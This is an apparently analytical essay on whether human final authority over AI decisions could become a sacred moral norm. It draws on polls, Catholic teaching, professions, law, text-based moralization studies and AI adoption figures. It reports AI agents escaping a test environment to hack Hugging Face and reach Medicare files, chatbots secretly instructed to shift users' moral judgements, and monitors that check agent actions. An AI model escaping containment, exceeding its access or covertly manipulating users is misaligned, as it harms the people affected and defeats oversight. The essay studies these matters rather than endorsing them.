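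Neither 2026 paper repeats the older experiments with a current AI model. The delegate in the donation studies was a neural network that the researchers had trained on other participants' choices, and participants knew only that it was an AI. People who talk to a chatbot every day might trust it more or less than participants trusted this network.

If doctors behave like these participants, human final authority will be hardest to maintain in decisions where dignity matters most. Doctors would most want to hand over the agonizing choices, and just having a program available might persuade them that it is good at making those choices.

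### How the five concerns rank

The table ranks the concerns by how well each could support an unconditional rule of human final authority.

| Concern | Does it hold when the AI system decides better? | Does it require a person to have the last word? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-government | Yes | Yes, for the community, but not in each case |
| 2. Dignity | Yes, though lives may outweigh it | Yes, and it requires more than a veto |
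| 3. Accountability | Yes | No, because liability can take its place |
| 4. Disgust or unnaturalness | Yes, until people get used to AI | No, it is a reason to remove the AI |
| 5. Harm | No, it reverses | Only while the person decides better |

Self-government ranks first among the moral concerns human authority could draw on, because better AI does not weaken the argument for it and because people already defend elections in the same way. Dignity is a close second. It covers individual patients, whom self-government leaves out, so anyone concerned only with hospitals and courts could reasonably rank it first. But patients may prefer to waive it, and even Susienka allows exceptions.

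Harm comes last, although telling people that a practice endangers others is the best-tested way to get them to see it as a moral matter. A campaign for humans to have final authority would therefore probably start with the harm AI systems do. Before the systems' record became better than the doctors', the campaign would have to persuade people that dignity or self-government is also at stake.

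## What could trigger the change, and who would carry it

To be effective, a campaign that starts with the harm AI systems do seems to need victims people can identify, someone they can blame, and a clear link between the harm and the practice. The Dreyfus affair had a named victim, officers who covered up their mistake, and a secret trial that connected the two. Smoking never had a scandal like that, but Hirayama's research gave campaigners a victim anyone could picture, a woman with lung cancer whose husband smoked at home.

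In the case of human final authority, the practice at issue is letting an AI system make decisions that nobody can refuse or reverse. An accident will turn people against this practice only if they believe that a person with the final say would have prevented the accident. Otherwise they may conclude that the company should have tested its product better, or that nobody should have built it.

### Break-ins, leaked files and targets

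In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had taken part. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, mentions the attack among several incidents in which agents from major companies breached the websites of businesses, research institutions and government agencies.

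People could easily blame OpenAI, but the victim was a company, and few people grieve for a company. The incident is also oddly related to delegation. The agents attacked without permission, so nobody had a chance to refuse, which is a more complete breach of human authority than using any program to decide loans. Yet hardly anyone would respond by saying that a human should have decided whether to hack Hugging Face. The obvious complaint is that the agents could escape and should have been better contained, so the public probably learned that the system was insecure.

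An OpenAI agent also gained access to files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The possible victims are easier to picture in this case, because almost every Australian has a Medicare card. But a patient whose records leak wants them secured, and her complaint is much the same whether a program or a thief opened them. If the agent had instead refused to pay for her operation, she would have wanted to know why no official could overrule it.

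Australians had already been through something closer to that with the Robodebt scheme. From 2015, the government calculated welfare debts automatically, with much less checking by officials than before, and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". Victims testified by name, there were ministers to blame, and the harm was directly linked to the removal of human checks. Even so, the commission condemned the scheme mainly as unlawful and unfair, and a lawful, accurate program would have escaped both criticisms.

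AI-assisted targeting in war comes closest to being the right kind of trigger. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers had spent about twenty seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender proposed in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the account and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the report was accurate, the victims had names and families, the officers and their commanders were to blame, and the complaint was that a human should have decided. The officers did formally decide, so the case also shows that formal human authority can mean little in practice.

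In August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross drew a similar lesson about weapons in general. In a joint statement quoted in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), they warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They also warned that advanced weapons were increasing the risk to civilians, but the red line concerns whether a human or a machine selects the target.

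Distance is the main weakness of this trigger. Joas thought that suffering abroad changes a society's values only when people feel responsible for it, and voters in a country at peace may not. Others will feel responsible but blame the war, since a missile strike kills a family even when an officer has carefully chosen the target.

### Polls from before and after July

American polls show no jump in alarm after the break-in. In a poll from 9 to 11 May, reported by YouGov (2026), 71 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too fast. In late September, 64 per cent said so in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The fall means little because the pollsters were different, but we would expect at least some rise if the break-in had transformed public opinion.

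About eight in ten people in the September poll also said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The summer's incidents may not explain this, because large majorities already held similar views. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach in December 2025, and the Sentience Institute found a similar majority for keeping AIs subservient in 2023. Such questions can hardly register a change when the majority is already this large. Pollsters could learn more by measuring moral conviction, as Skitka and colleagues do for other issues.

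"Human control" is also ambiguous. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in the September poll, brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity. Someone with that film in mind wants to keep AI from escaping, but might be happy for a program that works as intended to allocate donor livers.

An older survey deals more directly with who decides. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that in June 2025, a year before the break-in, about six in ten Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, while 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had. Escape may not be people's main worry. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes research in which voters, asked which worried them more, leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

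A trigger can also work against human authority. Suppose the transplant doctor refuses a program's proposal, the patient dies, and his widow learns that the program had been right. She could blame the doctor and clearly link the death to his veto, and a newspaper could print her husband's photograph. Patients saved by a doctor's refusal often don't know it, so they are less likely to speak in defense of the veto. As AI systems improve, stories like the widow's should become more common.

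### What carriers have to work with

People forget a scandal unless somebody keeps teaching its lesson. Several institutions could keep teaching that humans should have final authority over AI, and each has its own interests.

| Carrier | How it hands a norm on | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | Sermons, schools and teaching documents | Moral influence, with little money at stake |
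| Doctors and lawyers | Long training, licences, discipline by colleagues | Work, fees and standing |
| Trade unions | Contracts and strikes | Members' jobs |
| Armed forces | Training, orders, military courts | Command over their own weapons, but also speed against an enemy |
| Legislatures | Statutes that courts and inspectors enforce | Votes and donations |
| AI companies | The design of their products | Customers' trust, but also sales of systems that replace human decisions |

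### The Catholic Church

Rozin expected Protestant cultures to moralize most readily, but the Catholic Church has made unusually detailed statements about AI. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. According to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the note argued that intelligence in the full sense involves conscience and responsibility, so no algorithm can replace human discernment. The note also warned against lethal autonomous weapons. It came from Vatican departments and carried less authority than the document that followed.

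That document was *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical Pope Leo XIV issued on 25 May 2026. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of papal teaching to the Church's 1.4 billion members (The Spokesman-Review, *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control*, 2026). Leo called for slower AI development, close regulation and independent oversight. He wrote that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable (quoted in CBS News, *Pope Leo calls for "disarming" of AI in technology-focused encyclical*, 2026).

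On 30 October he went beyond war. According to Silverman, he wrote that any decision about people's lives, their freedom or the use of force "must always remain subject to" human oversight, and that the overseers must be well informed, responsible and effective. This would cover decisions about liver transplants and prison sentences as well as missiles. Oversight can mean less than having the final say, but an overseer who could not refuse anything would hardly be effective. Because he wrote "always", the rule would apply even to a program that makes better decisions than people do.

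In the same post, however, the Pope weighed one good against another, saying that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. That judgement is sensible, but it leaves open what to do about a system that is both powerful and predictable. It also shows that some of his reasons are practical, even though his rule sounds sacred.

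The Church can pass the rule on to people who never read encyclicals. The US bishops' conference (USCCB) has turned the passages on war into a teaching resource with short, numbered principles that a teacher can put on a classroom wall. One forbids armies to hand the power to kill to a machine and requires that this power stay under "self-aware, responsible human control".

But Catholics do not adopt everything their Church teaches. Most American Catholics accept contraception, which the Church has forbidden for generations. The Church can also be slow to condemn a wrong. In the encyclical, Leo apologized for the Church's part in justifying slavery, which many ordinary campaigners had opposed before the Church did. Its teaching on AI will probably have the most influence where Catholics already feel that something is wrong and want a reason.

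### Professions, unions and armies

Doctors would be natural guardians of the transplant rule. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", to stress that the technology should assist doctors, not replace them. Medicine is also unusually good at handing down norms, because students spend years copying senior doctors and the profession controls licences, so it can punish those who ignore its standards.

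Patients seem to want a doctor involved too. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent chose the AI alone, 14 per cent chose a human alone and 81 per cent wanted both. Keeping the human even when the AI is more accurate could reflect strong support for human authority, but respondents gave up nothing by asking for a second opinion, and two readers may catch problems that one would miss. The answer "both" also doesn't show whose reading respondents think should prevail if the two disagree.

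Lawyers have already had a small trigger. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Their colleagues could learn from the case that a human should have checked the brief, and could associate that lesson with two named men. The following year the American Bar Association's ethics committee told lawyers that they may not rely solely on such tools for work that calls for professional judgement. A lawyer who breaks the rule risks her licence, so she has a reason to follow it even if she doesn't believe in it.

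Both professions have an obvious self-interest. A doctor who defends her veto is also defending her job. If patients suspect this, the rule may become less sacred to them, as values did in Ruttan and Nordgren's experiments. A medical association would be more convincing if it defended the patient's right to have a doctor consider his case, even when that takes up doctors' time or exposes their mistakes.

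Unions have the same problem to a greater degree, but they can also strike. In California the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, supported bills to require a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2023 and 2024. A driver who can take the wheel has real final authority, so the union's demand fits the rule unusually well. Theusch, the driver who mentioned *The Terminator*, told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. Americans in that poll were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control.

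A worker's interest and a moral conviction can support each other for a long time, but they conflict when the company offers a good settlement. If drivers accepted generous pensions and let the trucks run without drivers, they would have been defending their livelihoods, which is reasonable but doesn't make the driver's authority sacred.

Armed forces already train people to treat certain decisions as belonging to certain ranks. US Department of Defense policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officers can teach recruits that rule and discipline those who break it. However, the word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgement is enough for each weapon, so the rule is a convention rather than a taboo. Commanders want to control their weapons, but they may accept less human judgement in order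 to fire before the enemy does.

### AI companies and their staff

Some leaders of companies that sell AI have spoken for restraint, though such companies might seem unlikely to champion limits on it. At the launch of the Pope's encyclical, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that every leading AI laboratory works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", as The Spokesman-Review reports. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development after current and former employees warned that AI could kill everyone. That month OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

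These statements and decisions mostly concern how fast companies should build AI and how safe it is. A company could satisfy all of them by developing a program slowly and testing it well, and still sell it to hospitals to make decisions without a doctor. Employees can object more freely than their employers because they can resign over a principle and don't answer to shareholders. But engineers who fear that AI could cause human extinction may not care about preserving the transplant doctor's veto.

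Companies may influence the norm more through their products. Many AI agents ask for permission before they send a message or delete a file. Users practise final authority several times a day if they consider each request, but not if they click "approve" every time.

### Whether law comes first

Legislatures can write the rule down before anyone feels strongly about it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, once its duties apply, will require that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override them. In September 2026, California banned employers from firing people solely on an AI system's decision. A violation of the California ban is closer to something a bystander could recognize, because a worker can ask who decided to dismiss her, and if the AI system alone did, the employer has broken the law.

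The ban could also be easy to evade. A manager could approve a program's list of dismissals without reading it, and the decision would formally be a human one. The ban would help workers only if courts required more than a signature.

The history of smoking suggests that laws don't last unless people believe in them. American states soon repealed their early bans on cigarette sales, but later restrictions, which many non-smokers had wanted, survived. The California ban also followed organized demand, from unions in the state that had backed an earlier, broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025.

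Comparing Europeans with Americans is a rough test of whether such laws create conviction. Since 2018 people in the European Union have had a right, with exceptions, to avoid decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. Americans have no equivalent national right, so if the law had made human authority a moral matter, Europeans should care about it more. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, people in the five EU countries agreed only very slightly more than Americans did that machines should never decide on life and death without human control. That statement concerned life and death, whereas the law also covers decisions such as those about loans, and answers were so near the top of the scale that there was little room for differences. Still, there is no sign in the survey that eight years of legal protection produced a stronger conviction.

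A statute can still help indirectly by changing routines, which Madsen and Verschraegen thought mattered more to rights than declarations did. Before a young personnel manager in California has any opinion about who should decide on dismissals, she will learn that a person does. The rule starts as a convention for her, and she would presumably drop it if the legislature did. It could become a conviction if someone later tried to take it away and she found that she minded.

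Law seems more likely to follow an organized minority's conviction and then spread the habit to everyone else. Americans' reactions to the Supreme Court's ruling on assisted suicide showed that people who already hold a conviction don't take their morality from the law.

### AI systems as carriers

Chatbots now compete with churches and unions for moral influence. Teng, Zhong and colleagues put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at about 900 million, and many ask it for advice. If chatbots can change moral judgements, they could strengthen or weaken support for human authority over AI.

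In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the midpoint of 5, and for severity when it was below.

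Forty-seven people returned about two weeks later. Their average rating of the acts they had judged severely fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Twenty-six of them had also judged some acts leniently, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the persuasion.

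The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, but people who give an extreme answer one day tend to give a milder one the next even without persuasion. The neutral conversations should have revealed any such drift. But they mixed high and low starting ratings, which averaged 5.40, so falls in some could have hidden rises in others. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. A chatbot that pushed people in a randomly chosen direction would provide better evidence.

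*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a Russian study by Venerina, Koch and colleagues, who work for the bank Sberbank, compared how AI and social pressure influence moral judgments. In the experiment, 165 people answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. In another group, each participant joined a video call with six actors, who gave answers agreed in advance, and spoke after four of them. Two more groups heard a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice, and for one of these groups the recordings included a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the recordings gave answers that went against common moral opinion.

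The researchers measured how far participants' answers were from a predicted answer, and treated a lower score as more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. On this measure, one AI that gave reasons influenced people almost as much as a group of humans. The comparison isn't quite fair to the humans, because the actors gave answers without reasons. The scoring is also puzzling. The predicted answers came from the control group, which had heard from nobody, so closeness to them would normally suggest independence.

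The experiments make it plausible that a chatbot could shift people's views on delegation a little at a time, although neither team asked about human final authority, and an opinion of a nepotistic manager is easier to change than a sacred value. A company could instruct its chatbot to say that a doctor should always have the last word on a transplant, or to point out, accurately, how many patients die because of the doctor's mistakes.

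A chatbot that defended human authority could spread the idea efficiently, but it would be a strange way to do so, because users would be relying on a machine for their belief that people should decide for themselves. The company could also change the chatbot's instructions overnight. A priest or senior doctor who reversed a position after teaching it for thirty years would at least have to explain why.

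### What a party would do to the rule

For a value to be sacred in Tetlock's sense, a community has to share it and condemn those who would trade it away. If the rule about human authority became one party's cause, that party's members might hold it more fiercely, but they could no longer count on everyone else to be outraged when it was challenged. A politician from the other party could propose letting machines decide in return for cheaper hospitals and be applauded for it. Abortion shows the risk, since many Americans on both sides hold moral convictions about it, yet neither side's conviction keeps the issue from being put to a vote.

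Party loyalty also makes persuasion more likely to backfire. Skitka and colleagues expect this to happen when people hold a view because their group does. A campaigner who sounded like the other party could therefore lead someone who had never thought about human authority over AI to oppose it.

A 2023 poll described in The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think AI could threaten the human race. More recent surveys have found a wider political gap, including an NBC News survey reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) and a Politico survey reported in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The Politico survey grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote instead of their party.

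| Source and date of poll | Answer | Democrats or left | Republicans or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hill, 2023 | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% |
| Newsmax, February–March 2026 | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Blaze Media, September 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% |
| Pointer, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

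The gap between the parties on the pace of AI was 5 points before the break-in and 22 points after it. Different pollsters produced the two figures, so some of the change may come from their methods. But a real change is plausible, because President Trump spent the intervening months arguing against a slowdown, and voters often follow their party's leader on questions they have not made up their minds about.

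The division is mostly over what to do about AI. In the Politico survey, 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, though people on the left were more likely to see a significant risk. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center in which a bipartisan majority of nearly two thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

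According to the Los Angeles Times, the parties' points of agreement in September included keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. So opposition to AI is becoming partisan faster than attachment to human control, at least as far as these polls can separate the two. This is good news for anyone who hopes the rule of human control could become sacred, and a reason to keep it separate from campaigns against AI in general.

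Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI yet. In the NBC survey, 20 per cent of voters thought Republicans would handle it better and 19 per cent chose Democrats. In September the figures were 21 and 23 per cent, and 39 per cent trusted neither. A Republican pollster who worked on the NBC survey called the issue "up for grabs", which suggests that a party will soon try to claim it.

Those who carry the change could also divide people without meaning to. Pope Leo has clashed repeatedly with the Trump administration over its war with Iran. *Pope Leo warns of AI fueling warfare in first major theological document* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, himself a Catholic, advised the pope to be careful when he talked about theology. The encyclical that limits autonomous weapons also declares the doctrine of just war outdated and makes the treatment of migrants the "litmus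 test" of social justice. An American who dislikes those passages may reject the limits on autonomous weapons too. Unions pose a similar risk because they mostly support Democrats.

The agreement on human control is also untested. Republicans in the September poll were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to compete with countries such as China. A voter can want both until someone argues that an officer's veto gives the Chinese army an advantage.

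## How long moralization takes, and how fast decisions are being delegated

The case for a sacred human authority also assumes that the rule can take hold before people get used to letting AI systems decide. Judging this assumption requires a rough idea of how long moral change usually takes. Experiments are little help because psychologists have rarely followed the same people for more than a few months, but printed texts cover much longer periods.

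### How to date a moral change

*Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly Americans associated more than 20,000 words and phrases with morality over the past 150 years. It uses a collection of over 400 million words of American English, divided by decade from the 1850s to the 2000s, and 1.8 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. The method has five steps.

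1. They started with a survey from 2011 to 2018 in which people read a word and named whatever came to mind. It covered over 12,000 English words, with 100 responses to each.
2. They counted how many of the responses appeared on a list of 1,718 moral terms. If 30 of the 100 responses to "smoking" were words like "bad", its moral relevance would be 0.30. A separate score, moral polarity, shows whether the moral responses were mostly positive or negative.
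3. Nobody ran such surveys in 1870, so they looked for a substitute in print. For each period, they recorded which words tended to appear side by side, and used a language model called BERT to summarize how writers used each word.
4. They trained a neural network to predict the survey scores from the most recent texts in each collection.
5. They then gave the network the earlier texts, and it estimated the scores that a survey would have produced at the time.

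The method assumes that people's associations reveal their moral views. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Moral Association Graph*, found support for this assumption in half a dozen datasets.

Ramezani and colleagues tested the network by holding back a fifth of the words during training and comparing its predictions for them with the survey. The correlations were 0.67 for moral relevance and 0.68 for polarity with the collection going back to the 1850s, and 0.65 and 0.67 with the New York Times. The predictions therefore account for a bit less than half of the variation between words. That is accurate enough for studying thousands of words together, but the prediction for any single word could be far off.

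This check covers only the present, so the researchers had to judge the estimates for the past by whether they were plausible. Names of diseases scored much higher on moral relevance than random words, as the researchers expected, but that doesn't show that the network can date a change. Better evidence is that countries and peoples scored higher in decades when they were at war than in decades of peace, although the difference was small (0.15 standard deviations).

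The network also learned how print relates to moral associations only from recent texts. If Victorian writers expressed disapproval in words that have since lost their moral force, the network would probably miss some of it.

Moral vocabulary as a whole changes too. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, found that general moral terms such as "good" and "evil" became much rarer in texts between 1900 and about 1980 and then recovered, while words about harm became much more common after 1980. A careless researcher could mistake such a shift for a change in attitudes to one practice. Ramezani and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often a concept appeared in print and its moral relevance (a correlation of 0.08). That is somewhat reassuring, but they measured how often texts mentioned a concept such as disease, so the result doesn't rule out an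 effect from changes in how often people used moral words.

### What the texts show about pace

Change across whole categories of concepts looks very slow. Ramezani and colleagues calculated a rate of change for each of 117 categories, such as diseases, weapons and family relationships. Judging by the scale of their graph, the rates range from a fall of about 0.04 standard deviations per unit of time to a rise of about 0.06. The paper describes that unit as a decade in one place and as a standardized measure of time in another. If it is a decade, a category rising at 0.06 would take about 170 years to gain one standard deviation. If it is the standardized measure, it would take even longer.

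But these rates come from fitting a straight line to 150 years of averages, which would hide a rapid change in a single concept. The researchers found that most of the concepts with the sharpest increases were connected with major political events and social movements.

Moral associations can also weaken. Supernatural beings such as gods, devils and ghosts lost some of their moral relevance over the period, while diseases gained some. Related concepts tended to gain or lose moral relevance together, so attitudes to delegation might change along with attitudes to medicine or the law.

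The method is seriously limited as a way to measure how quickly a value can become sacred. The longer collection is grouped by decade, so it can't distinguish a change that took two years from one that took nine. The New York Times collection gives yearly figures, but it covers only twenty years of one liberal-leaning newspaper. Both collections end before modern chatbots existed and contain only what American editors chose to print.

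They also measure moral association rather than sacredness. A word can score highly because people argue about it constantly. A value that nobody questions might rarely appear in print, just as parents seldom write that their children are not for sale.

### Surges and settled norms

Some moral language appears quickly and then fades. The word "axis" gained much moral relevance in the 1940s, when it referred to Germany and its allies. It then lost most of that relevance before peaking again in the 2000s, possibly because President George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil". In the New York Times, political topics had higher moral relevance in presidential election years and lower relevance afterwards. The jump in moral headlines about AI after ChatGPT's release could also be temporary.

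Attitudes to smoking took decades to change, and other changes have taken longer. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used an earlier text method to trace shifts in moral sentiment towards slavery and democracy over centuries.

The norm against using nuclear weapons is a useful intermediate case because it concerns a new technology. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In 1964 President Johnson said there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. No country has used one in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, but within twenty years of the weapons' first use, leaders had also come to talk about them as different in kind from other weapons.

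Public opinion on same-sex marriage changed at a similar speed. In Gallup's polls, support among Americans rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 53 per cent in 2011. Much of that change was people giving up a moral objection, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly people acquire one. Still, the two cases suggest that fifteen or twenty years is quick for a lasting change.

A surge has become a settled norm when people still follow the rule after the event that provoked it has passed, and teach it to children who don't remember the event. Researchers can't observe either in the first few years.

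### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows why some changes take much longer than others. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of adults hold a moral conviction that people should have the last word over AI, and we want to know when the share will reach 50 per cent.

In one version, nobody changes their mind, but each year 2 per cent of adults die and the same number of young people reach adulthood. If 80 per cent of the newcomers hold the conviction, compared with 20 per cent of those who die, the share of adults who hold it rises each year by 2 per cent of the 60-point difference, or 1.2 points. The required 30-point rise then takes 25 years.

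In the other version, the population stays the same, but events convince a tenth of the unconvinced every year. The unconvinced share falls from 80 per cent to 72 per cent in the first year and to 64.8 per cent in the second. After *t* years it is 80 × 0.9<sup>*t*</sup> per cent, which reaches 50 after about four and a half years.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| What changes the share | Assumption | Years from 20% to 50% |
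|---|---|---|
| Generations | 80% of newcomers hold the conviction | 25 |
| Generations | 50% of newcomers hold it | 50 |
| Generations | 20% of newcomers hold it | Never |
| Events | A tenth of the unconvinced change their minds each year | About 4.5 |
| Events | A fiftieth change their minds each year | About 23 |
| Events | A tenth change their minds, but a twentieth of the convinced lapse | About 6 |
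| Events | A tenth change their minds and a tenth of the convinced lapse | Never |

The faster version depends most on the assumption that events keep convincing people year after year. A single shocking year would raise the share from 20 to 28 per cent, and the share would then stop rising. Whether people stay convinced matters almost as much. If they lapse as quickly as others change their minds, the share approaches 50 per cent without ever reaching it. The election-year surges in the New York Times suggest that lapses are common.

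It is also optimistic to assume a steady tenth, because the easiest people to persuade usually change their minds first. Support for same-sex marriage grew by about 1.7 points a year between 1996 and 2011, much closer to the slower version.

In the slower version, the result depends mainly on what young people believe. Assuming that 80 per cent of them hold the conviction is generous for a generation that grew up with chatbots. If only 10 per cent did, the overall share would fall by 0.2 points a year. The rate at which generations replace each other matters less, since lowering it from 2 to 1.5 per cent would lengthen the wait from 25 years to 33.

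Even reaching 50 per cent would not make the rule sacred, since the other half of the country might still happily trade it away.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

The Census Bureau's survey, the main official measure of how many American firms use AI, asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used it in any business function in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent had done so from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Bureau's figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. Among healthcare and social assistance businesses, it rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent.

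If the national share kept rising at that rate, half of American firms would use AI by about the end of 2029, sooner than in even the faster version of the calculation. But adoption does not rise steadily. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* describes a decline in late 2025, based on an older Census question that asked only about using AI to produce goods or services.

The U.S. Census Bureau broadened that question in November 2025, so the earlier figures are not comparable with later ones (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). It changed the wording again in October 2026, following a presidential order, and now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI".

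Estimates of how many firms use AI also depend on whom researchers ask and how they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when larger employers count for more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

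These figures don't show who makes the final decision. A restaurant that asks a chatbot to write a menu counts as one firm using AI, and so does a bank that lets a program refuse loans without anyone checking. In a survey reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, only 6 per cent of small-business workers who used AI said they automated work with minimal human involvement. Businesses that build Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into their own software seem to delegate more. In 2025 Anthropic classified 77 per cent of these uses as automation, compared with about half of the uses on its website.

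### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic's scale for measuring this has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It had not reached full autonomy in any area the company measured.

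According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic reached this figure by taking about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. It used Claude to investigate how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model to rate the level of automation. The figure therefore comes from one unusual company and depends on ratings by its own product. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of AI.

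A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is far faster than any moral change in the historical texts. But the percentage measures who does the work, and a person can keep final authority while doing hardly any of it. A researcher who works closely with Claude and accepts everything it proposes may have lost her authority in practice, even though the scale would rate that work as less automated.

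Anthropic's figures on monitoring bear more directly on who can refuse. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that an online monitor checks every action by the company's AI agents before they carry it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Automated systems therefore do most of this checking, although the figures leave out the corrections researchers make in their ordinary work.

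The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A firm in that position can hire more reviewers, slow down or review less carefully, and the last is the cheapest.

A direct way to measure final authority would be to test whether people can still use it. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could occasionally give the transplant doctor a bad proposal in a simulation and record whether she refused it. If she caught nine in ten one year and four in ten a few years later, she would be losing her authority even though the rules had not changed.

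### Habit and reaction

Early delegation could make human authority harder or easier to moralize. People may get so used to letting AI systems decide that it no longer occurs to them to object. Or they may see what happens when nobody can overrule a system, and start to regard human authority as worth defending.

The evidence that people are getting into the habit of delegating decisions is indirect. Anthropic found that people using Claude still made most of the decisions about what to do but left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. Over seven months, they increasingly gave it whole tasks. They may have become more comfortable with delegating, but Claude may also simply have become better at the work.

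Workers can also form the habit before their employer has a policy. In the small-business survey, 19 per cent said employees experimenting on their own had mostly driven adoption, while 11 per cent said the organization had directed it. A medical association that eventually tells doctors to make the final decision themselves may find that they stopped doing so years earlier.

The strongest reason to expect a reaction is that the sharpest increases in moral language have mostly followed major events. Signs of a reaction appeared in September 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and other company heads urged a slower pace. But American polls had shown no clear jump in alarm after that summer's incidents, so company leaders seem to have reacted more than the public did.

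The history of smoking shows that a very common habit can still become a moral matter. But non-smokers could see and smell the smoke they were breathing, and the delegation of decisions to AI is much harder to notice.

People therefore seem likely to accept delegation out of habit in routine decisions such as loans and job applications, where each mistake affects few people and they may never learn that a program made it. A moral reaction is more likely where people have delegated little so far and a failure would kill someone, as with weapons. Either outcome is possible for transplants, because the stakes are obvious but only specialists can tell a bad proposal from a good one.

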